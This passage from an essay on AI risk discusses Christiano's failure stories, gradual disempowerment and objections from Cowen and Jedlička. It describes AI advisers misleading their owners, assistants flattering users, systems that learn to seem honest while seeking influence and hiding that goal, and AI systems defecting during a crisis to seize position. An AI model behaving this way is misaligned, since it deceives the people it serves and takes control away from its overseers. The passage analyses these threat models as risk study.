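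Ownership only protects people if they can direct what they own. In Christiano's story, investors hold shares in very profitable companies but rely on advisers who mislead them about what their money achieves. These advisers are misaligned, so the example fits *Thoughts*, which accepts that moderate misalignment could do the damage without any AI seeking power. The essay describes a version in which businesses have to use AI systems that give their owners a tiny benefit and spend over 99% of the resources on things the AI prefers. Customers choose assistants that flatter them, and people who warn about the trend seem to be attacking everybody else's way of life. *Thoughts* finds this version more convincing than expected, but doubts that moderate misalignment would last, since millions of AI researchers could be working to correct it.

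One of the disempowerment paper's authors defends a stronger claim in a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. If several states in an arms race each had a superb AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to be first to make a threat they couldn't withdraw. The author is unsure which is more likely, and says it depends on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

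The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the decline would get very far. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he points out that any single person is already powerless against a society united against them, yet societies rarely unite in this way. He sees no good argument that enough AI systems would collude against humans, and expects checks and balances to continue. This is a good objection to a takeover by many AI systems acting together, but it is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which depends more on competition than on collusion. A lone worker has been fairly safe partly because employers and governments needed workers, and under gradual disempowerment they no longer would.

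In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI. Christiano mentions populist reform movements but predicts that they will generally be badly directed. Jedlička seems right that a smooth loss of control is unlikely. Resistance could change the outcome, especially if it came while institutions still depended on people, but conflict could also push governments to automate their armies sooner.

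Neither side has much evidence about how people would respond to changes on this scale. Whether AI systems are consistent is almost irrelevant to the dispute, which is about ownership, cooperation and politics.

### Systems that want influence

Christiano's second story is much closer to a takeover. Training tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If one of them belongs to a system that wants influence and understands its situation, that system will score well, because good scores bring an AI system more work and trust. Developers who reward it for seeming honest may then teach it only to seem honest.

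Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to seek it, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

This route requires a system to keep wanting influence through training and years of useful work, and to hide that it does. Inconsistency would hurt it most in hiding the goal. If it had a 1% chance each day of revealing the goal, it would have about a 3% chance (0.99³⁶⁵) of getting through a year without a slip. Running many copies would make a slip even more likely. But if developers successfully corrected each small failure, they might never see one large enough to make them reconsider how much they relied on AI.

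Eventually, society might depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then cause a few to fail. Their failures would make the crisis worse and put other systems in conditions unlike their training, so more would fail. Any systems that seek influence would have less reason to behave well, because they would gain more by securing a strong position for after the crisis. They would not need to plan this together, since each would be responding to the same crisis. People could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens.

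A commenter on Christiano's essay worries that readers will think it rules out robot armies, even though machines would have to control most of the useful military force to overpower humanity permanently. Another commenter suggests that AI systems could cooperate far better than people if they merged their utility functions, but adds that this might be harder for systems without utility functions. An inconsistent system might therefore cooperate less reliably with other AI systems in a takeover, as well as serve people less reliably.

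Ordinary systems could cause most of the damage in such a crisis, because they can fail at the same time without pursuing any goal. Christiano thinks the crisis would differ from a normal accident because people would afterwards face powerful systems that still sought influence and that they probably couldn't remove. If no system still sought influence, the survivors would have terrible damage to repair, but no system would be trying to stop them.
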